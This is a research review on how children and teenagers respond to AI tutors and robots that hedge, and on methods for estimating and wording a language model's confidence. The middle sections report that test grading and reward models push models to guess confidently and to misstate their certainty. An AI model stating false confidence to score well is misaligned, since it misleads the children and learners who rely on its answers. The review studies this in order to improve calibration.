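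Children can judge machines and people by the same rules and still trust them differently, because they may start with different expectations. Suppose a child is 95% sure that a smart speaker knows about animals and 60% sure that a classmate does, and that an informant who knows is right 95% of the time while one who doesn't is right half the time. If each gives one wrong answer, by Bayes' rule the child should still be 66% sure that the speaker knows, but only 13% sure about the classmate. After a second mistake, the figure for the speaker falls to 16%. An observer who stopped after one mistake would think the child was making excuses for the machine, even though the child had applied the same rule to both.

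Much of the evidence fits the view that children use similar rules for people and machines but start with different beliefs about what each knows. These beliefs depend on the subject, and children can change them as they learn more. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 6- to 9-year-olds robots that differed only in colour, and described one as able to think and remember, another as able to feel emotions, and another as able to feel hunger and pain. Children trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one for facts but not in a social task, much as a sensible person would choose between human experts. They trusted the thinking robot over the one with bodily feelings in both tasks. The differences in how children rated the robots emerged between ages 7 and 8.

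In Flanagan and colleagues' game, older children gave some weight to a robot's apology but none to a woman's. Starting beliefs can't easily explain this difference, and the Bayesian calculation doesn't predict it. But this is one result from one game, so it is weak support for a separate theory of machines.

Teenagers distinguish people from machines more explicitly. The young people interviewed in Leibniz-HBI's *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart* described AI as a technical system with no body, feelings or personality, but some of them also called it "omniscient". Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person therefore doesn't protect a teenager from overestimating it. In Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (2025), 164 children aged 7 to 10 compared Google with a person on questions about the past, present and future. Girouard-Hallam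 and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that children see technology as limited in predicting the future but close to all-knowing about general facts.

This belief matters most when the assistant hedges. When a person says "I'm not sure, it might be a whale", a child can easily imagine why, because people forget things and haven't seen every animal. A child who believes that the assistant knows every animal has to explain the same sentence differently, perhaps by deciding that the assistant misheard, is broken or is playing a guessing game. That child may understand every word of the hedge and still ask the assistant again instead of checking with someone else.

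## What happens when a machine hedges to young people

Very few experiments have measured how young people use a machine's answers when it expresses doubt. The most direct one involved teenagers close to adulthood. Most of the others varied something other than the machine's expressed doubt, such as a general warning or a request for help.

### A robot that sounds sure or unsure

In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed electric circuits with a Furhat robot, a talking head with a face projected onto a mask. The students' average age was 17.7, and 31 were male.

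Each student judged whether eight statements about circuits were true or false. Their classes had already covered the topics. For each one, the student first chose an answer on a screen. The robot then gave its answer, presented four arguments for it and asked for the student's final decision. The robot was right about six statements and wrong about two, and the students got no feedback during the task.

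The researchers varied how sure the robot seemed on four of the questions where it was right. Fourteen students always heard a neutral robot. For the other 26, it seemed certain in one half of the session and uncertain in the other, with its words, voice and face changing together. To check the effect, 59 people from a technical university rated short clips of the robot from 1 (highly uncertain) to 7 (highly certain).

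| | Certain | Neutral | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example wording | "I'm convinced that it's true" | "I replied that it is true" | "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true" |
| Speech | 10% faster | Normal speed | 10% slower, with pauses and fillers |
| Face | Open smile, wide eyes, direct gaze, slow nods | Neutral | Tilted head, half-closed eyes, pursed lips, shifting gaze |
| Average rating of the clips | 5.50 | 4.45 | 2.86 |
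| Times a student first disagreed | 18 | 23 | 14 |
| Times the student then switched | 17 (94.4%) | 19 (82.6%) | 10 (71.4%) |

The percentages cover only the 55 cases in which a student initially disagreed with the robot. In the other 105, the student already had the same answer as the robot.

Students were less willing to follow the robot when it seemed unsure, as one would expect from research on human speakers. But the difference is between one refusal to switch when the robot was certain and four when it was uncertain. If the robot's manner had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about one time in seven in a simple comparison of these counts. González-Oliveras and colleagues got a much stronger result (p = 0.001) with a statistical model that accounts for each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Some effect is likely, but 14 cases are too few to show how large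 it is.

The uncertain robot also seemed only mildly uncertain. It was rated 2.86, about one point below the middle of the scale, while the neutral robot scored slightly above the middle. In a second check, 23 researchers with experience of the Furhat watched longer clips from the experiment and couldn't reliably tell the certain robot from the neutral one. So an assistant that states its answers plainly may already seem fairly sure of them.

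The main limitation is that the robot expressed doubt only about right answers. On a true-or-false question, a student who disagreed with a right answer had started with the wrong one and would stay wrong unless they switched. The hedges therefore increased underreliance. Four of 14 student answers stayed wrong after the robot sounded unsure, compared with one of 18 after it sounded certain.

A well-calibrated assistant would hedge mostly when it was wrong, so the same reluctance to switch would protect students. The experiment didn't include a robot that was both unsure and wrong, but as an illustration, suppose hedging reduced acceptance of wrong answers by the same amount, from 94% to 71%. In 100 cases where a student started with the right answer and the robot argued for the wrong one, students would keep 23 more right answers if the robot hedged, but they would still give up 71.

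### When the robot is wrong

The robot gave its two wrong answers in a neutral manner, on the two questions that students had found easiest in an earlier test. The next table shows how students' answers changed after they heard the robot's arguments, with counts calculated from the reported results.

| Robot's answer | Students right at first | Students right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right (six questions) | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
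| Wrong (two questions) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| All eight questions | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

The students did better with the robot than without it, but they were exactly as accurate as the robot, at 75%. If they had kept their own right answers whenever the robot was wrong, they would have reached 86%. A good confidence cue is supposed to make this possible by showing students when to rely on themselves.

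Thirty of the 40 students finished with the wrong answer to both of these questions, and only one got both right. Yet when asked afterwards how often the robot had been correct, the students gave it an average of 3.9 out of 5, or 78%, which is close to the truth. The questionnaire may have made them more doubtful because it implied that the robot had made mistakes. Knowing roughly how often a robot is wrong doesn't help much in judging whether a particular answer is right.

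The researchers also tested whether the robot's manner on earlier questions affected how students responded to its wrong answers, and found no statistically reliable effect. The share of right answers to these questions fell by 58 percentage points when the robot had just sounded certain and by 29 points when it had just sounded unsure. That difference is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but it also depends on how many students in each group had the right answer to begin with. For now, these teenagers resemble the preschoolers Juteau and colleagues studied, who mostly treated a speaker's confidence as information about the current answer.

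### Arguing for a wrong answer

*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, using a geometry problem that the students demonstrably knew how to solve. This experiment addresses the possible objection that the students in the circuits experiment didn't understand circuits well enough to resist. The researchers ran it in June 2024 with 22 students from one Swedish class, 19 of them male, with an average age of 16.5.

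Each student worked through three parts of the problem with the robot. In the last part, angle Y is twice angle a, by a theorem about angles in circles, but the robot insisted that Y was four times as large. By then, 21 of the 22 students had stated the right relationship or named the theorem, and the remaining student did so while arguing with the robot.

Fourteen students still accepted the robot's answer. Three did so as soon as it disagreed with them, and 11 did so after a debate in which it offered up to six arguments. The other eight never accepted it.

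This robot didn't sound especially confident. It had a neutral voice and acted as a fellow student, asking questions and making suggestions. One of its arguments was "I think it looks like Y is four times as large as a." So "I think" didn't protect most of these students, even though children start to distinguish it from "I know" at around age 4. A teenager may hear "I think" in a debate as politeness rather than doubt. The robot never said anything as explicit as "I might be wrong." González-Oliveras and colleagues hypothesize that such a phrase would strengthen students' resistance, but they leave testing this to future research.

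Some students may have agreed just to end the argument, because the robot finally asked them to choose between its solution and their own while two experimenters were in the room. But the persuaded students rated the robot's mathematical knowledge higher right after the session than before it, while those who had resisted rated it lower. The gap between the two groups had shrunk about ten minutes later, before anyone had told the students that the robot was wrong. Accepting a robot's mistake may therefore briefly raise a student's trust in it.

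The students who gave in had reported much more frequent use of AI chatbots, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for those who resisted. They also had a lower opinion of their own ability in maths. With only 19 students in this comparison, either difference could be a coincidence. But the researchers then predicted that experienced chatbot users would follow the robot more in the circuits experiment, and the prediction was correct. Students with above-average experience accepted its wrong answers 71% more often than the rest. This doesn't show that using chatbots makes teenagers more trusting, because trusting teenagers may use them more.

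### A general warning in a maths class

A blanket warning is easier to provide than a calibrated hedge, since the developer doesn't need to know which answers are doubtful. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, tested a blanket warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 during ordinary lessons at a secondary school in Tokyo in autumn 2025.

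The pupils used a tutoring program to practise solving pairs of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. The researchers had written all of these in advance, so Maddox never made a mistake. Twelve randomly chosen pupils in each of seven classes saw a message that began "Maddox can make mistakes" and told them to read his messages thoughtfully and think critically about his guidance. The others saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" The message appeared three times, once for each new method the program introduced.

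| Average per problem-solving step | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 |

The warned pupils requested 45% more hints, but errors and time showed no reliable difference. The evidence for the hint result is fairly weak. Its p-value of 0.02 wouldn't quite be significant after a strict correction for testing three outcomes. The number of requests also varied widely between pupils, so a few who clicked for hints constantly could have raised the average.

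Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils who heard that a source could be wrong may have asked it for more help because they doubted a hint and wanted another to clarify it. This would be a poor way to check, because a second hint from the same source can expose a contradiction but can't reveal a mistake that both hints share. A pupil who checks a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot again has the same problem.

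The researchers also suggest that the warning made pupils less sure of themselves. If pupils felt they could no longer rely on Maddox's authority, they may have paid more attention to what they didn't understand, and the hint button was the obvious place to get help. If so, the warning reduced their confidence in their own work without reducing their use of Maddox.

The warning's wording could also explain the result. Besides mentioning mistakes, the warning included an instruction to think critically about "the guidance you receive", which the other message lacked. That instruction may have drawn pupils' attention to the hints. Some pupils may also have clicked through the hints to get to the answer faster, which tutoring-system researchers call help abuse.

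The program recorded hint requests but not whether a pupil asked the teacher or looked at a neighbour's screen, so its logs can't settle the question. Many pupils also missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers didn't report whether the warning affected learning. If the extra hints reflected careful thought, we might expect the warned pupils to have spent longer on each step. They spent 18% longer on average, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

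Since Maddox was always right, a pupil's best strategy was to believe him. The experiment could therefore have detected harm from unnecessary doubt, but the error rate showed no clear sign of it. The experiment couldn't show whether a warning serves its purpose of helping 12-year-olds catch mistakes, because Maddox didn't make any.

### A chatbot that hedges every answer

Tiffany Li and her colleagues first measured how often people learning science and maths noticed a chatbot's errors without help. They then tested a chatbot that expressed doubt in every answer. The participants were probably adults, so the results apply only indirectly to teenagers.

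In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants were college students and adult learners who had an online textbook and could search the web. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it correctly.

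Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This strategy fails when people know little about a topic, which is usually when they need a tutor.

Participants with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, whereas the Swedish students with more experience were more likely to follow the robot. The two studies measured different things. Frequent chatbot users may be better at spotting a suspicious answer on a screen, but also more willing to yield to a machine that argues back. The difference in age could matter too. There is currently no good basis for assuming that experience alone will teach teenagers when to doubt an assistant.

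In the second study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to help learners use a chatbot that makes mistakes. They compared versions of the chatbot in a quasi-experiment, meaning they didn't assign participants to groups entirely at random. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the version that always expressed uncertainty, which fits what other researchers have found when chatbots hedge to adults. But the effects on learning were mixed.

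One possible reason is that a learner who hears doubt in every answer also rejects some correct ones. Learners who look up the rejected answers elsewhere aren't harmed, but those who give up on the questions will learn less. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep people engaged in learning even when they stop using the chatbot. When every answer is hedged, learners can't tell which ones to check, as with a blanket warning.

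The other version gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors in logic, but they didn't consult other sources more often. A gap in an argument may be easier to see when there is less text around it. If this also works for younger readers, shortening answers could help them without any estimate of the model's confidence. But a child can't spot faulty reasoning in a short answer that only states a wrong fact, such as "It's a whale".

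*Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes the research programme as research on adult learners. This is the main reason to think the second study, like the first, didn't involve schoolchildren. A 13-year-old who hears doubt in every answer might become more careful, as these learners did in some respects, or might soon stop noticing the doubt.

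### Children under 12

No published experiment seems to have given children under 12 both hedged and plain answers from a chatbot or voice assistant and had them decide which to accept, though one may exist. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues' research on smart speakers that say "I don't know" comes close, but that reply, unlike "It might be a whale," gives children no answer to accept or reject.

Ozturk and colleagues' chatbot-building workshops included some of what such an experiment would need. In the version for students aged 10 and over, each reply came with a bar showing the model's confidence from 0 to 100. The bar was separate from the slider that made the chatbot's wording bold or hesitant, so students could see when a bold answer had a low score. They could also have a second model check the reply. But the students chose the tone themselves, so the workshops are a poor guide to how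 they would respond to hedges they hadn't asked for.

The closest experiment with younger children involved a robot that had trouble playing a game. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 children aged 6 to 10 (average 8.6) in the Chicago area. In a tablet game, each child took turns with a small robot to choose squares that might hide gold. They played on separate boards, so neither player's choices affected the other.

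The robot announced a problem four times during the game. Twice its camera had disconnected, and twice it didn't know which square to choose. It then told half the children that it would take a guess, and asked the other half, "Can you help me?" Within each half, it spoke neutrally to some children and emotionally to others, saying, for example, that the problem made it "so scared".

Afterwards, the children rated how honest and trustworthy the robot was, on a scale from 0 to 3. The robot that asked for help averaged 2.72, and the one that guessed averaged 2.43. The difference was statistically significant and didn't clearly depend on the child's age or on whether the robot sounded emotional.

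Flanagan and colleagues take this as evidence that a robot can earn trust by admitting weakness and asking for help. The experiment supports only the part about asking, because both robots admitted the same problems and neither hid them or carried on confidently. The children may have liked being useful or having a robot listen to them. Nearly all the children whose robot asked for help gave it advice about the game at least once.

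The ratings are also weak evidence of whether children would believe the robot's answers. The robot was choosing squares on its own board, so a child lost nothing if it guessed badly. One child might give the robot a high score for honestly admitting that it was guessing, and sensibly ignore the guess. Another might like the robot so much that they gave it a high score too and believed whatever it said next, which would put them at greater risk of overreliance.

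Children who heard the robot say it was scared or stressed felt closer to it if it then asked for help than if it guessed. They were also keener to play with it again (2.60 versus 1.92 on the same scale). An assistant that sounds worried about its uncertainty but gives children nothing useful to do may therefore put them off.

An assistant that is unsure can give a child something to do by asking for help, provided the child can supply the missing information. If it can't tell whether a picture shows a whale shark or a whale, it could ask, "Can you see gill slits on its side?" A whale shark has them and a whale doesn't, so a seven-year-old who looked would have evidence that doesn't depend on how sure the assistant sounded.

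## Obtaining a confidence estimate worth expressing

To hedge only the answers that are likely to be wrong, a developer needs a confidence estimate for each answer, which a chatbot's reply doesn't include. Developers can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model to rate its confidence as a number.

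### The probabilities of the words

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "whale" gets 0.9 and then "shark" gets 0.8, the answer "whale shark" has a probability of 0.72.

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these numbers anyway. But companies that sell access to their models often withhold the numbers, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a firm building a children's app on another company's model may not be able to use them.

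The probability also applies to a particular wording, not to the fact it expresses. "A whale shark" and "It's a whale shark" mean the same thing, but each gets only part of the probability. Long answers score lower than short ones because each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers often adjust for length.

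Models that write out their reasoning before answering create another problem. The reasoning usually determines the final answer, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was bad. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found an average gap of 36 percentage points between these probabilities and the model's actual accuracy on one set of factual questions.

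### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a chatbot three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one date would have looked plausible alone, but the disagreement between them shows that the chatbot was guessing.

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) therefore used a second model to group answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. They tested Llama 2, a family of models now well out of date. Leaving out the quarter of trivia questions with the most varied answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%.

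Generating ten answers to see whether they agree takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes some more. A more serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1. In Tomani and colleagues' tests, agreement between answers was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to primary-school maths problems. That is discouraging for homework help, though newer models may do better.

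### A number the model states

A developer can also tell the model to give a probability from 0 to 100 with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in models trained to follow instructions, the stated number is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities.

The confidence number a model gives is itself generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request and with who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe research in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it came from a user. The usual failure is overconfidence. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) examined five commercial models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found calibration errors of up to 44%.

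The hedges a model writes without being asked are weak evidence of doubt, at least in Llama 2. Tomani and colleagues counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in that model's answers. The count flagged about half of the questions that had no answer, but it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on ordinary questions.

None of these estimates shows where the doubt comes from. An assistant may be 55% sure of "whale" because the photo is blurry or because the model has little information about whale sharks. The child should take another photo in the first case and look the animal up in the second, so the developer needs another way to work out which advice to give.

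### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns patterns from a huge amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

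That explains the mistakes but not why a model states them so confidently. Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance scores better than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure, and developers want high scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

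"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold and penalize wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. With a 95% chance, it would gain half a point on average. For a children's assistant, someone would have to decide how many right answers it's worth withholding to prevent one wrong one.

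The later stages of training seem to make a model's confidence less accurate without making it useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, and become less so when companies train them to follow instructions and please human raters. Tomani and colleagues also found that training on human ratings made Llama 2 more confident, but its uncertain answers were still more likely to be wrong. A developer can correct confidence scores that are too high but still track accuracy. If answers rated 95% turn out to be right 60% of the time, the assistant can treat 95% as 60%.

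### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They had the model state a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, with each answer, and subtracted the squared gap between that number and the outcome:

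reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model answers "whale shark" and has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27 |

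Stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the reward by 0.15 when the answer is right but lowers it by 0.45 when it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the stated confidence is *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*. The average reward is then *p*², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases it.

The second property would be lost if the reward were only the squared penalty, because a model could get a perfect score by answering "It's a teapot" and stating a confidence of zero. Under the combined reward, the teapot answer earns 0, while the whale shark answer with an honest 60% confidence averages 0.36. Damani and colleagues also show that the more familiar logarithmic penalty can't replace the squared one, because it has no upper limit. With that penalty, the whale shark answer would average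 about −0.07, which is lower than the teapot's 0.

The formula still gives no credit for declining to answer, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average. The model therefore learns to answer and attach a low confidence estimate. The developer has to decide how the assistant uses that estimate.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, where 0 is perfect.

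| Test questions | Ordinary reward: accuracy / calibration error | New reward: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| Maths, after separate training on maths | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

The improvement barely reduced accuracy. But on unfamiliar questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points, mostly because of overconfidence, so an answer rated 80% might have only a 60% chance of being right.

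To know which answers to check, a child needs confidence ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the new training improved this only on unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure for the ordinary model's token probabilities was 72%, even though those probabilities were far too high. On unfamiliar questions, the new training scored 68% and the token probabilities 60%.

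The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Leaving out the analysis raised the error on familiar questions from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened the output by more than half. Having the ordinary model write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so telling an assistant to think about how sure it is isn't much of a substitute for training. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

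These methods produce a number. Choosing words to match that number is a separate step, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models did it poorly.

### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

AI companies publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

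In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated a probability for each answer. The researchers scored each model by the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing this way, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

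This score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, so 0.103 doesn't mean the best models' confidence estimates were nearly perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones from the same family and generation. This matters for children's products because a toy maker may well choose a small model to save money.

Newer models can still be very overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved maths problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Its average estimated chance of success on the 87 problems that counted was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Choosing problems this way favours those the model had overrated, which probably makes it look more overconfident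 than it is. The ratings were still informative, since the model solved three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89% but only two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%.

Other tests measure whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored barely above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

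Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply that out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. Claude's nine extra right answers come with 17 extra wrong ones, which is worse overall for a child who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The test doesn't show whether the wrong answers were hedged.

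An update can also change how often an assistant guesses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Developers therefore have to check each new version. None of these results covers the newest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Questions as children ask them

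Children often ask questions that are short, misspelled or based on a mistake. None of these studies measured calibration on questions like these, though other research may have. Damani and colleagues found large errors on unfamiliar questions, so good calibration may not carry over to children's questions.

Suppose a child who wants to know about whales types "how big is wales". The model may answer, correctly and with 99% confidence, that Wales covers about 21,000 square kilometres. All three methods would give this answer high confidence, because they estimate whether it fits the question as the model interpreted it.

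A short question can cause the opposite problem. When asked "how big is a whale", a model might give the length of a blue whale one time and that of a sperm whale the next. The answers disagree, so the model looks unsure, even though each is correct for its species. The assistant should ask which whale the child means.

When a child asks "why do whales have gills", a model's confidence may apply to the wrong claim. The model could be very sure that gills are for breathing underwater and never mention that whales don't have them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report, the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview included resistance to false premises, and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But resisting more false premises makes a model more accurate without showing that it is less confident when it misses one.

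A developer can test an assistant's confidence estimates by collecting real questions from children, having an adult work out what each child meant, and grading the assistant's answers against that meaning. With 100 answers that the assistant rated 70% likely to be correct, the share that is correct will usually fall within about nine percentage points of the true rate, which is close enough to reveal serious overconfidence. Misspelled questions and questions with false premises each need a separate sample of 100 such answers, because good results on ordinary questions could hide bad results on these.

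## Putting the estimate into words: whether calibration reaches the child

A good confidence estimate helps a child only if the assistant's wording reflects it and the child can infer it from that wording. Researchers have studied both steps in some detail, but almost all the listeners in these studies were adults.

### Hedges that don't match the model's confidence

Chatbots have usually hedged very little unless asked to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only 5% of the answers contained any confidence cue when the prompt didn't request one, compared with 65% when it asked the models to show how sure they were. But the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the certain-sounding answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the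 wording was informative even though it was far too confident.

Human preferences seem to be part of the cause. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings, often using a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Zhou and colleagues gave one reward model the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize, which give no credit for "I don't know", also push models away from expressing uncertainty.

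Newer models have the same problem. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged only 7.5% of its answers. In their own analysis of five commercial models, hedges sometimes matched the errors perfectly and sometimes accompanied the right answers. A child who learned to distrust "maybe" from a model that hedged its right answers would end up worse informed.

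Models can also be bad at turning a number into words, even when given the number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, for instance of a flood next year, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it used stronger phrases for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, but no other model scored above 0.78. Giving the models the exact figure instead of 100 estimates didn't help, so their difficulty was with choosing words, not arithmetic.

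The models also had to describe how precise each forecast was, meaning how tightly the estimates clustered. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this. An assistant naming an animal in a photo needs only the first skill, choosing a phrase that matches a probability. Its developer can do that without relying on the model, by using a few lines of ordinary code to look up the phrase for 55% in a table.

### Training a model to hedge faithfully

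In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used such a table to train the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, first measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question agree. For example, a model might answer "What is the biggest fish?" with "whale shark" six times and "blue whale" four times. Each "whale shark" answer agrees with five of the other nine (56%), so the method rewrites it as "It is likely that the biggest fish is the whale shark." Each "blue whale" answer agrees with only three (33%) and gets "somewhat doubtful".

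The researchers did this for 5,654 trivia questions and then trained the model on its own rewritten answers. After that, the model could add a suitable hedge to a single reply without having to answer the question ten times.

The researchers measured how closely the strength of a model's wording matched how consistent its answers were. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. A model that always sounds certain also scores 0.5. Three small models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Asking for hedges in the prompt raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. In the model the researchers studied most closely, training lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

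The table shows the phrases and how often that model used each one on a hard trivia test.

| Agreement with the model's other answers | Phrase | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 20–30% | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 40–55% | Possible | 7.2% |
| 55–70% | Likely | 6.4% |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | 3.0% |
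| 80–90% | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 90–100% | Certain | 1.8% |

More than half the answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". Those labels are reasonable for a model that got only 22% of these questions right, but they sound strange in conversation. Someone who asked who directed the film *Two of Us* could get the reply "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A young child might well remember only the name. For the lowest confidence bands, "I don't know" would be clearer and safer.

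The phrases are easy to change. When Eikema and colleagues tried another list, which included "maybe" and "good chance", the match was slightly better (0.80 against 0.78). A developer could therefore use words that young children know, but would first have to find out what likelihood children take "maybe" to mean.

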